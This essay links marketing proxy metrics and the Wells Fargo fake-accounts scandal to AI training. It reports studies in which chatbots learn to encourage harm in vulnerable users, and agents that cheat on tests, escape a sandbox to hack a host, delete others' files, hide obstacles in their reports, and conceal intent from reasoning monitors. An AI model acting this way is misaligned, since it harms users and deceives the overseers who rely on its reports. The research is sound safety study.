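At first, harmful behaviour could raise the ratings given by every simulated user. The original model had behaved well except in some cases of action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued.

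### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Many real users would give a chatbot a poor rating for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. Vulnerable users rewarded encouragement, and the others rewarded sound advice. Each conversation began with background about the user. For vulnerable users, it implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and for the others, that they made independent decisions.

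Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the others appropriate advice. In two test conversations that differed only in the user's character traits, the trained model encouraged one user but not the other.

An invented example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose users give ratings between 0 and 1, and 2% of them are vulnerable.

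| Policy | Vulnerable users' rating | Other users' rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.788 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 |
| Encouragement for vulnerable users only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.802 |

Targeting raises the average rating by only 0.014, which a manager comparing two versions of the chatbot might not notice. But training acts on individual conversations, and encouragement raises the rating by 0.7 in a conversation with a vulnerable user. With β = 0.1, the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty implies that this increase multiplies the odds of encouragement by about 1,100, whether vulnerable users make up half the population or one in a thousand.

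That formula doesn't describe Kahneman–Tversky optimisation exactly, and a rarer group also provides fewer examples to learn from. Still, Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect weakened as the vulnerable share shrank.

An overall KL divergence would also reveal little. If the original model encouraged vulnerable users 1% of the time and the trained model always does, the divergence in those conversations is 4.6. The average over all users is only 0.09, far less than the 1.4 from picking the best of ten answers.

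A model can target people only if it has information about them. In the *Moloch's Bargain* experiments, each text went to a whole audience, so the model couldn't adapt its claims to the most credulous reader. Paid raters are usually anonymous to the model too, which limits it to tactics that work on raters in general. But a chatbot's users describe their own lives and problems, and some chatbots store these details for later conversations.

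### Tests and filters that missed it

The sycophancy in the 2025 GPT-4o update affected so many users that OpenAI noticed it within days. A model that behaves badly with only a few people is harder to catch. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. Even the models trained entirely on vulnerable users often scored about the same as the original model. The therapy model trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference, probably because the test questions didn't resemble the conversations in which it misbehaved.

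The researchers then tried to prevent the problem by adding examples of safe and unsafe answers from two public datasets to the training data. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on the public tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

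In their other approach, a second language model, GPT-4o mini, removed harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried giving it a general instruction to look for harm, a set of written principles, and a five-point scale of harm with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they kept the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

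In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed many of the harmful conversations, but the models could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned instead to raise doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning the weather at the destination. A user would eventually discover that a ticket didn't exist, but might never realise that the chatbot had discouraged a trip because it couldn't book it.

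The researchers also let a therapy model trained with 10% vulnerable users write out its reasoning before it answered. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, even when this required misreading the user's situation. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model actually arrives at an answer, but a reviewer would rarely have found an admission of bad intent in it.

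### How far the experiment goes

The main limitation is that the users were simulated. The researchers instructed them to reward harmful answers in certain situations, so the experiment shows that training can find and exploit such ratings, but not how many real people would give them. The action-advice setting is especially artificial because users had a good experience after making the harmful choice, which Williams and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. They didn't test real users because repeatedly deploying and retraining the models would have been expensive and, in these settings, ethically questionable.

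The model was also small, and by late 2026 it is several generations old. The researchers found similar harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the problem is unlikely to be peculiar to Llama. A larger model might resist this training better, or it might recognise vulnerable users from weaker clues.

The background text made vulnerable users easy to recognise. The researchers report that the result also held when the text didn't describe these users as gullible, so the model didn't depend on that clue. It presumably still needed some consistent difference between the groups. Real conversations contain such differences, for instance in how people write about their problems, but the signals are noisier, and some people who seem vulnerable would reject bad advice.

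### A column of scores and a pattern of behaviour

Epsilon's segmentation was explicit. An auditor could have sorted a list by score, checked the ages of the people at the top, read the letter they were about to receive and counted how often each person had paid the same client. The figure of 12,000 people defrauded more than 20 times came from Epsilon's own data. The sales still continued for nine years, because the people who saw this information had reasons not to act on it.

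A chatbot trained on ratings segments users implicitly, by tending to answer some people differently, and has no column of vulnerability scores. A developer has to infer the segments from its behaviour, for example by changing one detail about a user and comparing the answers. The researchers knew which detail to change because they had created the two groups. A developer who doesn't know would have more than a million combinations to try with 20 yes-or-no facts about each user.

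Reading real conversations would help because, unlike a standard test, they include vulnerable people. If a model mistreats 2% of its users, a random sample of 100 users has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If it mistreats 0.1%, the chance is only about 10%, even though 0.1% of 500 million users is half a million people. The reviewer must also recognise the harm, which is easy when a chatbot encourages drug use but difficult when it only advises against a trip.

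Responsibility is also easier to trace in the marketing case, because prosecutors could use emails to show what Epsilon's staff knew about each client. In the experiment, nobody selected the vulnerable users as targets, and a company that trained a chatbot this way might have no employee who knew that the chatbot treated such users differently.

Averages hide the harm in both cases, and breaking them down by group helps only if the measure includes the harm. In the invented example, targeting raises the vulnerable users' average rating from 0.2 to 0.9. A developer who checked every group's ratings would conclude that the new model had helped these users most. A response model would likewise rank the people who paid the same scheme more than 20 times as the scheme's best customers.

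## When those being measured game the measure: bank staff and AI agents

A propensity model can affect the number of orders only by choosing who gets a letter. It can't change the order records, so if it chooses badly, the firm can see the result in its sales. But people whose jobs depend on a number can often change the number itself. So can some AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running programs, searching the web and using other tools.

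### Accounts per household at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, built its branch business on cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. From at least 2000 until 2016 it published the average number of accounts and products per household. The bank told investors that it sold customers only what they needed and would use, so a rising average was supposed to show that customers were trusting it with more of their finances.

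Much of what is known about how this went wrong comes from Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four of the bank's directors oversaw and the law firm Shearman & Sterling helped prepare. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) calls such reports only nominally independent. It points out that the directors published theirs two weeks before a shareholder meeting, after a leading adviser to shareholders had recommended voting against all four. The directors therefore had a reason to blame managers more than the board. However, in a 2020 agreement with the Department of Justice, the bank admitted facts that support the report's main findings.

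The head office set yearly sales targets for each region, and the regions passed them down to branches. People at the bank called them "50/50 plans" because the leadership expected only half the regions to meet them. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Bankers who missed their targets risked public criticism, a poor review or dismissal. The lawyers read 1,341 records of employees who had left after investigations. These employees often blamed sales pressure for their misconduct but seldom mentioned the bonuses.

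Wells Fargo staff forged signatures, ordered cards nobody had requested and opened accounts in customers' names without asking. For the period from May 2011 to July 2015, consultants identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts that customers may not have authorised. They counted suspicious patterns, not proven fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* gives a total of up to 2.1 million unauthorised accounts.

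The targets made the problem worse each year, because managers based them on the previous year's sales and rarely allowed for the fake ones. Suppose a branch can sell 1,000 products a year that customers want, and its target rises by 10% a year. If it reports 1,100 sales in the first year, 100 of them are fake. Meeting the next two targets, 1,210 and 1,331, would take 210 and 331 fake sales.

### How staff defeated the checks

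The bank's leaders knew that sales counts could mislead them. In 2004 Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, warned in an email that looking at one measure alone would produce unfunded accounts of little value. The bank therefore also tracked the funding rate, the share of new accounts where customers deposited more than a minimal sum. The rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012.

At one point, bankers got credit for a new account only if it received $100. Some moved the money from the customer's existing account without permission, or deposited their own money and withdrew it afterwards. The head of the Arizona region, whose methods Tolstedt held up as a model, told a manager to keep branches within the 87.5% guideline for funded accounts and mentioned the "opportunity costs" of funding every account. The bank intended the guideline as a minimum, but it had become a target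 that let branches leave one new account in eight empty.

The bank also surveyed its customers. Some employees replaced customers' phone numbers or email addresses with false ones so that the bank couldn't reach anyone who might give a poor rating or reveal an unauthorised account. One branch manager did this herself and told her staff to do the same, and at least 192 phone numbers were deleted as a result. Good survey results were one reason the chief executive, John Stumpf, was slow to question how the branches sold products.

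Adding measures therefore gave employees more records to falsify, but it was still somewhat useful. The funding rate recovered after 2012 and passed 95% by 2016. Better sales are a more likely explanation than more fake deposits, because the number of suspected fake deposits fell steadily from late 2013 to July 2015, while the bank was lowering its targets and tightening its controls.

### What managers and investors saw

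The suspect accounts barely affected the published average, which was 6.16 products per household at the end of 2013. When the directors' consultants excluded all unfunded accounts, suspected fake deposits and potentially unauthorised credit cards, the average fell by at most 0.04 in any quarter. This was partly because the bank usually closed unfunded accounts within 90 days. A manager who watched only this average could not have detected the fraud.

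The Department of Justice nevertheless describes the inflation of the average as substantial. The two accounts are compatible, because the department's description also covers products that customers had agreed to but didn't use. A debit card could stay in the average for up to four years without a transaction. The bank's staff found that as many as 10% of the products counted had not been used in the previous 12 months, which would be about 0.6 products per household.

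The bank's average described most households fairly well, but the bank rewarded growth in the average, which was even less reliable than its level. In 2013 the average rose by 0.11. Of this, 0.04 came from starting to count money-transfer accounts, which the bank didn't disclose to investors, and the rest came from an increase in products that had been inactive for at least a year. The bank still reported record cross-selling.

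Falsified records misled people higher up, but managers also had accurate warnings. In 2004 an internal investigator called the problem a "growing plague". By 2012 regional heads were regularly objecting that the targets led to worthless accounts and misconduct. In late 2013 Stumpf learned that the bank was dismissing about 1% of branch staff each year for sales violations, and concluded that the other 99% were behaving properly. But the 1% included only people the bank had caught, and it was a new 1% every year. In a 2015 email defending the branches, he wrote that about two-thirds of those dismissals were for gaming the monitoring, for example by changing phone numbers. He doesn't seem to have considered that this made the monitoring less trustworthy.

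The board saw even less. In May 2015 its risk committee asked for the total number of dismissals and received a presentation that mentioned 230, although the bank had dismissed 1,327 people in 2014 alone. The directors learned only in September 2016 that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people in just over five years. It had also referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation. Wells Fargo abolished product sales targets that autumn, and in 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle the government's criminal and civil cases.

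### Agents that pass without doing the task

An agent that has to repair a program can write fixed answers into its code, as in the earlier example, but it may also be able to edit the tests that grade it. As with a funded account that no customer wanted, the record then shows a success without the work behind it.

Cheating can extend well beyond the test files. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes how, that July, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

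In a more systematic study, *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. An agent proves that it has broken into a system by finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the flag from the files that ran the test. Counting only honest passes, the success rate was 26.1%.

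The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure. Eight models still passed some tests by cheating, and four cheated more under an instruction against it. The methods also changed, from searching the web to probing the computers that ran the test. Bank employees made a similar switch when the funding check stopped them from getting credit for empty accounts.

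The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, counts an action as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the scope of the task. A language model reads each agent's reasoning and actions to flag cheating, but it can miss cases, so the institute treats the measured cheating rates as minimums. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in the institute's July 2026 results had cheated on hacking tasks and that most would not admit it when asked.

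### Rates in late 2026

The broadest current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was using and didn't report it.

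The table gives the share of runs in which some of the models cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
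| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Differences at the top of the table mean little, since each variant of a scenario ran only five times and the lowest rates may come from only a few runs. The larger gaps are too wide to be noise, and they occur even between models from the same company, such as Google's, whose rates range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

An agent can also mislead its user by leaving things out of its report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on what the company calls blocker deception. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially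 reduced these omissions.

A user who relies on the agent's report is then in much the same position as the bank's risk committee, which received a presentation without the number it had asked for. The GPT-6.2 models have the two lowest cheating rates in the table, so a low cheating rate doesn't guarantee complete reports.

### Cheating that spreads

What a model learns from getting away with a faked test result may matter more than the faked result itself. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites several studies, including *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, for the finding that reward hacking learned in training can spread to unrelated tasks. InternetUA also mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved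 more seriously.

Penalising cheating during training can teach agents to hide it. Vaid describes an experiment in which a monitor could detect cheating by reading agents' written reasoning. When researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and optimised strongly, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent. In another study, researchers penalised only the agents' final actions, and the agents again learned to conceal their cheating, including on tasks they had not seen before. A detector is a proxy for honesty, and it becomes less reliable once training rewards agents for satisfying it.

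Vaid's own 17 experiments, with more than 20,000 agents, show that cheating can also spread without training. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. It could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break the rules by writing code to satisfy the faulty test. One OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

In other experiments, the agents worked in teams and could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, marked "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When a reviewing model rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works partly as permission and partly as a demonstration of how to pass. The demonstration effect would explain why some agents copied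 cheats marked as rejected.

Both explanations also fit the bank. Employees who moved between branches took improper sales methods with them. One East Coast manager had learned on the West Coast to present debit cards as if they came automatically with an account. The bank also sent regional leaders to study the Arizona region, where they saw both its methods and head office's approval of them.

Cheating was a less durable habit in Vaid's agents than in people. When the same conversation moved on to a second problem, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat broke the rules again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated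 on the second. The models' weights stayed fixed, so a fresh agent did not inherit the habit through them. Training changes the weights, so a habit learned in training would appear in every copy of the model.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The experiments show how readily cheating can spread once it starts, but not how often it starts in agents that companies use.

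### Where a learned policy differs from a targeting model

Four differences separate a trained agent from a propensity model. The bank's staff shared all four with the agent to some degree.

| | Propensity model | Bank staff | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Ranking names on a list | Anything an employee can do in a branch | Any text or program it can write, and any tool it can use |
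| Access to the measurement | None | Account records, deposits and survey contacts | Often the tests, the files and the computer that runs them |
| Habits that carry over | None | Methods that moved between branches | Cheating on new tasks, after training or within a conversation |
| Recognising a check | None | Knowledge of the thresholds and surveys | Some signs of recognising tests |

Language models have an open set of actions, which is one reason they can find more errors in a reward model than a mailing policy can find in its estimates. Some of those actions also change the measurement itself. If a propensity model could place orders in customers' names, a firm that refitted it to maximise the order count might well end up with a model that did so. A propensity model only outputs a score, so this doesn't happen.

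Access to the measurement is the difference developers can most easily reduce, for example by keeping the tests on a computer the agent can't reach. The Hugging Face incident shows that a capable agent may get past such a barrier. When the score comes from a user, the barrier can't be complete, because the chatbot has to talk to that user. In the earlier experiment, some chatbots learned to exploit users who were easily influenced.

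A bad measure does more harm when its effects carry over to other tasks. A propensity model built for catalogues may choose poor recipients for a charity appeal, but it won't have learned to deceive the charity. A language model uses the same weights for every task, so a poor test in one part of its training can affect its behaviour on other tasks.

The GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than earlier models, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This doesn't show that the model behaves worse outside tests, but it makes the model's 0.8% cheating rate harder to rely on, because a model that behaved well only in tests would get the same result. Marketers don't have this problem with a propensity model, which gives the same customer record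 the same score in a test and in a campaign.

Knowledge and intent are easier to establish for the bank's staff than for AI agents. Most of the dismissed employees in the records admitted their misconduct, and many could explain why they had done it. An agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence, as with the therapy chatbot, so Vaid relies more on experiments that changed only the label on a cheat than on what the agents wrote about it.

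### Cheating is not inevitable

The low rates in Gray Swan's results are good evidence that a capable agent won't necessarily cheat. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. It had evidently found the fault, so it probably could have cheated. Vaid suggests that differences in how companies train their models may partly explain the gap between the models.

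However, a single test cannot show how honest a model is. The same Claude model cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, the reverse of the pattern in Vaid's own results. A developer who wants to know how an agent will behave with particular tools and tests has to try it with them.

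The bank's staff also acted under pressures that a trained model doesn't face in the same form. They had wages to earn and could lose their jobs, and their managers sometimes called several times a day to ask about sales. These pressures help to explain the bank's misconduct, but an agent can behave similarly without them. Training makes an action that scores well more likely, whether or not anything like fear or ambition is involved. Vaid's agents had no bonus to earn or job to lose, and their weights didn't change with the result, yet most of them copied an accepted cheat.

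This affects how much removing the pressure will help. The number of alleged sales violations at Wells Fargo fell from 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013 to 958 in the first quarter of 2016, after the bank had begun to lower its targets. Newspaper reports and closer monitoring probably contributed too. Agents' behaviour also depends on their situation. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a similar experiment with teams, only 4 of 68 cheated without that sentence. But clear instructions didn't eliminate cheating in the hacking exercises. If a model has learned in training to cheat, a company that uses it can discourage cheating with better instructions, but only further training can change the model itself.

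## Which marketing safeguards carry over to AI training

Marketers can catch or prevent many of the failures described so far, and AI developers use close counterparts of several of their methods. Some methods work in much the same way in both fields, but others rely on records of what customers did later, and developers seldom have such records for their users.

### Hold-out groups and judgements kept out of training

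Because a firm picks its hold-out group at random, comparing that group with the customers it mailed is valid even if the propensity model is badly wrong and the firm doesn't know why people buy.

However, chance can make advertising returns very hard to measure, even in large experiments. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 online advertising experiments with American retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, but in the median experiment the confidence interval for the return on investment was over 100 percentage points wide. An interval that wide could include both a 50% loss and a 50% return.

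The return on advertising is hard to measure because individual spending varies so much compared with the cost of showing someone an advertisement. The standard deviation of sales per person was commonly ten times the average. Suppose average sales are $10 with a standard deviation of $100, the firm keeps half of sales as margin, and the advertisements cost $0.20 per person. The advertisements pay for themselves if they raise average sales by $0.40. If a million people see them and another million don't, the difference in average sales between the groups has a standard error of $0.14, or $0.07 of margin, which is 35% of the cost. The 95% confidence interval then extends about 69 percentage points either side of the estimated return. The firm would need about 50 million people in each group to tell a 10% return from zero.

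Letters are easier to test because they cost more and so need a larger effect to pay off. With a purchase rate of about 3% and 10,000 customers in each group, the break-even uplift of 1.25 points is about five times the standard error. The firm also gives up $3,000 by leaving 10,000 people out of a mailing that earns $0.30 per letter.

The nearest equivalent to a hold-out group in AI training is a judge whose scores the developer never uses as a reward. Those scores show only whether a second judge also rates the model as improved, whereas a hold-out group shows what happens without the mailing.

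Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* using rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, three leading models from different companies graded the same answers. The researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit but all three outside judges rejected.

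With the weak judge, the share of rejected credits rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak judge's scores kept rising until the end or close to it, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have had no reason to stop. But on a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

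*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar check every 20 steps and points out that a fixed bias in either judge can't make one score rise while the other falls. But the effect of a bias may grow during training, as in the earlier example of a gold model that overrates long answers.

Judgements kept out of training also become less reliable if developers repeatedly use them to make choices. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that its developers tuned on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. It matched only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. Developers who have used one set of judgements to choose between versions of a model need a new set to measure how good the chosen version is.

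A randomised test on users is closer to a marketing hold-out. Suppose an update doubles the share of users who come to serious harm within a year, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. A test with about 235,000 users in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A large chatbot company has far more users than that, but it doesn't know which of them came to harm. Advertisers can record every sale but seldom have enough people to test.

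### Random variation and fresh preference data

A firm can use a hold-out group to measure how well its current mailing works. To find a better policy, it also needs evidence about actions it doesn't usually take. The catalogue firm lacked this evidence for its best customers because it had almost always mailed them. Firms can avoid such gaps by making some decisions at random.

Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, did this with digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe*. In a first experiment in 2018, 806 of the roughly 45,000 subscribers analysed received a discount from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The researchers used the results to estimate which subscribers should get a discount.

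In the second experiment, in 2019, they estimated this policy many times, each time from a different random resample of the data. A subscriber's chance of getting an offer was the share of estimates that recommended one, so if 90 out of 100 did, the chance was 90%. The newspaper therefore experimented most where the evidence was weakest. The 5,688 subscribers selected received one of six treatments at random: a thank-you email, a $20 gift card or one of four discounts.

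The best policy estimated from the second experiment would give the original discount to fewer than 1% of subscribers, one of two smaller discounts to roughly half, only the thank-you email to about a quarter, and nothing to about a quarter. If the newspaper hadn't tried these alternatives, it might have kept offering larger discounts than it needed to. The two experiments aren't exactly comparable, because the 2018 discount was automatic but subscribers had to claim the later ones. Yang and colleagues found some evidence that the relationship between subscribers' characteristics and their behaviour had changed, so they used only the newer data for the new policy.

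A language model already varies its answers, because it picks words at random according to their probabilities. But training can remove much of this variation. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the trained model gave the padded answer 98% of the time. If the developer collected ratings of 10,000 new answers, only about 200 would be plain.

Collecting new comparisons from the current model should help correct the reward model on the kinds of answer the language model has started to write, but there is less direct evidence for this than one might expect. Mahmoud and colleagues cite research suggesting that fixed rubrics can miss failures that appear as a model changes. Alibaba's title-writing model, which learned from live results on machine-written titles, did better than human writers. Aouad and colleagues calculated how much divergence a given amount of data can support, but they took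 all their comparisons from one fixed model and left adaptive collection to future work.

Developers must also decide which answers to have rated. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which selecting answers by how much several reward models disagreed about them worked no better than selecting at random.

But new ratings don't make approval a better guide to benefit. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained received new ratings in every round and still learned to encourage harmful behaviour. Random testing also has an ethical limit, since a newspaper can safely send thank-you emails at random but a chatbot developer can't give users random medical advice.

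### Counting errors by what they cost

An ordinary churn model gives the same weight to an error about a customer who spends $20 a year as to one about a customer who spends $2,000. In *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*, Lemmens and Gupta change the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, so that errors count for more when more profit is at stake. Their model predicts how much profit a retention offer would add for each customer, counting later spending and subtracting the cost of the offer.

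Suppose one model misjudges ten customers with $2 of profit at stake for each, and another misjudges three customers with $50 at stake for each. The first model makes more errors but loses only $20, while the second loses $150. The second model would still score better on an ordinary loss function.

This method made campaigns more profitable in the two field experiments mentioned earlier. An article from Rotterdam School of Management (2020), where Lemmens worked, quotes the researchers as saying that only the choice of customers changed, so there was no additional cost. The article says they speculate that a single campaign could raise a firm's overall profit by at least 4%.

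In AI training, the Bradley–Terry formula makes no allowance for how serious a difference is. Preferring an answer because the other has a clumsy sentence counts as much as preferring it because the other recommends a dangerous dose. A rubric can correct this by giving each criterion a weight. If all the criteria describe desirable features,

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

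The weights in Lemmens and Gupta's method come from customers' recorded spending, but a rubric's weights come from a person's judgement or from another model. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that reward it for being correct or for leaving something out. They suggest this is because listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the second.

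### Early measures checked against later results

A surrogate index predicts a long-run outcome from several early ones, so that a firm needn't wait for it. Yang and colleagues take the method from work by Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang. The firm starts with old records that contain both the early measures and the eventual outcome, and estimates

surrogate index = expected long-run outcome, given the early measures and the customer's characteristics.

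It then runs a new experiment, waits only for the early measures, and compares the average index in the two groups. For example, suppose that in the old records, subscribers who read a lot in their first six months eventually paid $300 and the others paid $200. If a discount raises the share of heavy readers from 40% to 50%, the index predicts an extra $10 per subscriber.

The prediction depends on three main assumptions:

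- The firm assigns the discount at random.
- The discount affects later payments only through the early measures.
- The early measures predict later payments as well in the new experiment as they did in the old records.

A discount that teaches subscribers to wait for the next one would break the second assumption, because their reading wouldn't reveal it.

Yang and colleagues based their index on payments and articles read during the first six months. A year later, they compared the results with actual revenue over 18 months. The policy based on the index earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber than one based on actual revenue, with a confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. Policies based directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not do detectably better than offering nobody a discount. The researchers estimate that their approach was worth $4–5 million over three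 years, but this figure comes largely from the index's forecasts.

*Doing More with Less* (Huang and Ascarza, 2024) shows that even when a firm has time to wait for the long-run outcome, training on it can work worse than training on short-term signals, because unexplained differences between customers accumulate over time. Suppose an offer adds $5 in the first month and nothing later, while each customer's spending varies randomly by $20 a month. The random variation is four times the effect after one month and about 20 times after 24 months. In simulations and a real application, targeting by short-term signals improved long-run results. This works only if the early signals capture the effect. The mail-order firm's deep discounts looked good early on, and the damage to later prices took about two years to measure.

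Firms with many past experiments can use them to test how well an early measure predicts later results. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used 200 tests at Netflix covering 1,098 versions of its personalisation algorithms. Their predictions from the first 14 days led to the same conclusion as the full 63-day results about 95% of the time. But a rule that always predicted "no effect" would have been right about 80% of the time, because roughly four in five versions had no significant effect after 63 days.

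Of the versions that the early measure would have approved, 79% had a significant benefit at 63 days. It would have approved 65% of all the versions with such a benefit and none that turned out to be significantly harmful. Netflix could make up for the missed improvements by running about 53% more of the shorter tests. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix also used 123 past tests to compare a new proxy metric with its old one, then adopted the new one.

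Such comparisons can mislead if the tests are small. A group that happens to contain more active users will score higher on both the early and later measures, so the two measures will seem related even if none of the changes had any effect. One solution is to split each test's users at random and compare the early effect in one half with the later effect in the other.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants agreed that an effect rarely changes direction between the short and the long run. Content quality is one exception. Facebook switched off some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users.

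An early measure can also stop predicting later outcomes once people optimise it. One participant gave the example of activity on day 7, which might predict activity on day 60 until a team starts sending notifications every seven days.

Sigerson and colleagues mention that chatbots may raise a similar problem, but their evidence comes from services such as social media, search and streaming. A chatbot company could validate an early measure against return visits, much as Netflix validated its own, but it would learn only what predicts return visits, not what helps users.

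A validated long-run outcome for a chatbot would have to matter to the user and should be recorded outside the conversation. Examples are a student's result in an exam taken without the chatbot, or whether a program still works six months after the chatbot helped write it. The company would randomly assign users to different versions and follow all of them, including those who stopped using the chatbot. It would need several such experiments to show that an early measure reliably predicts the outcome. According to Sigerson and colleagues, an index estimated only from experiments needs at least as many long-run experiments as it has early measures. The company would also have to repeat the check after training on the index, because a language model can find many more ways to raise a measure than a team sending notifications can.

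### Limits on contact and on optimisation

A contact limit caps how many messages a customer can receive in a given period, regardless of the customer's score. Firms need one because each campaign can look profitable by itself. *In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management* (Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an insurer that runs five retention campaigns a year and also makes offers to customers who call to cancel. The paper argues that firms should coordinate such efforts.

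Suppose every letter has a 0.1% chance of making a customer leave for good, and a customer is worth $110. Each letter then costs the firm 11 cents in lost future business on average. If the first letter in a month earns 30 cents, the firm still gains 19 cents. If the second earns only 10 cents, the firm loses a cent, although the campaign report shows a profit. A limit of one letter a month prevents this loss without anyone having to estimate it. Firms can also watch secondary metrics, such as complaints and requests to be taken off the list.

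In a test lasting over a year, Facebook sent some users only the most relevant notifications. According to Sigerson and colleagues, these users spent less time on Facebook than the control group at first, but more after a year.

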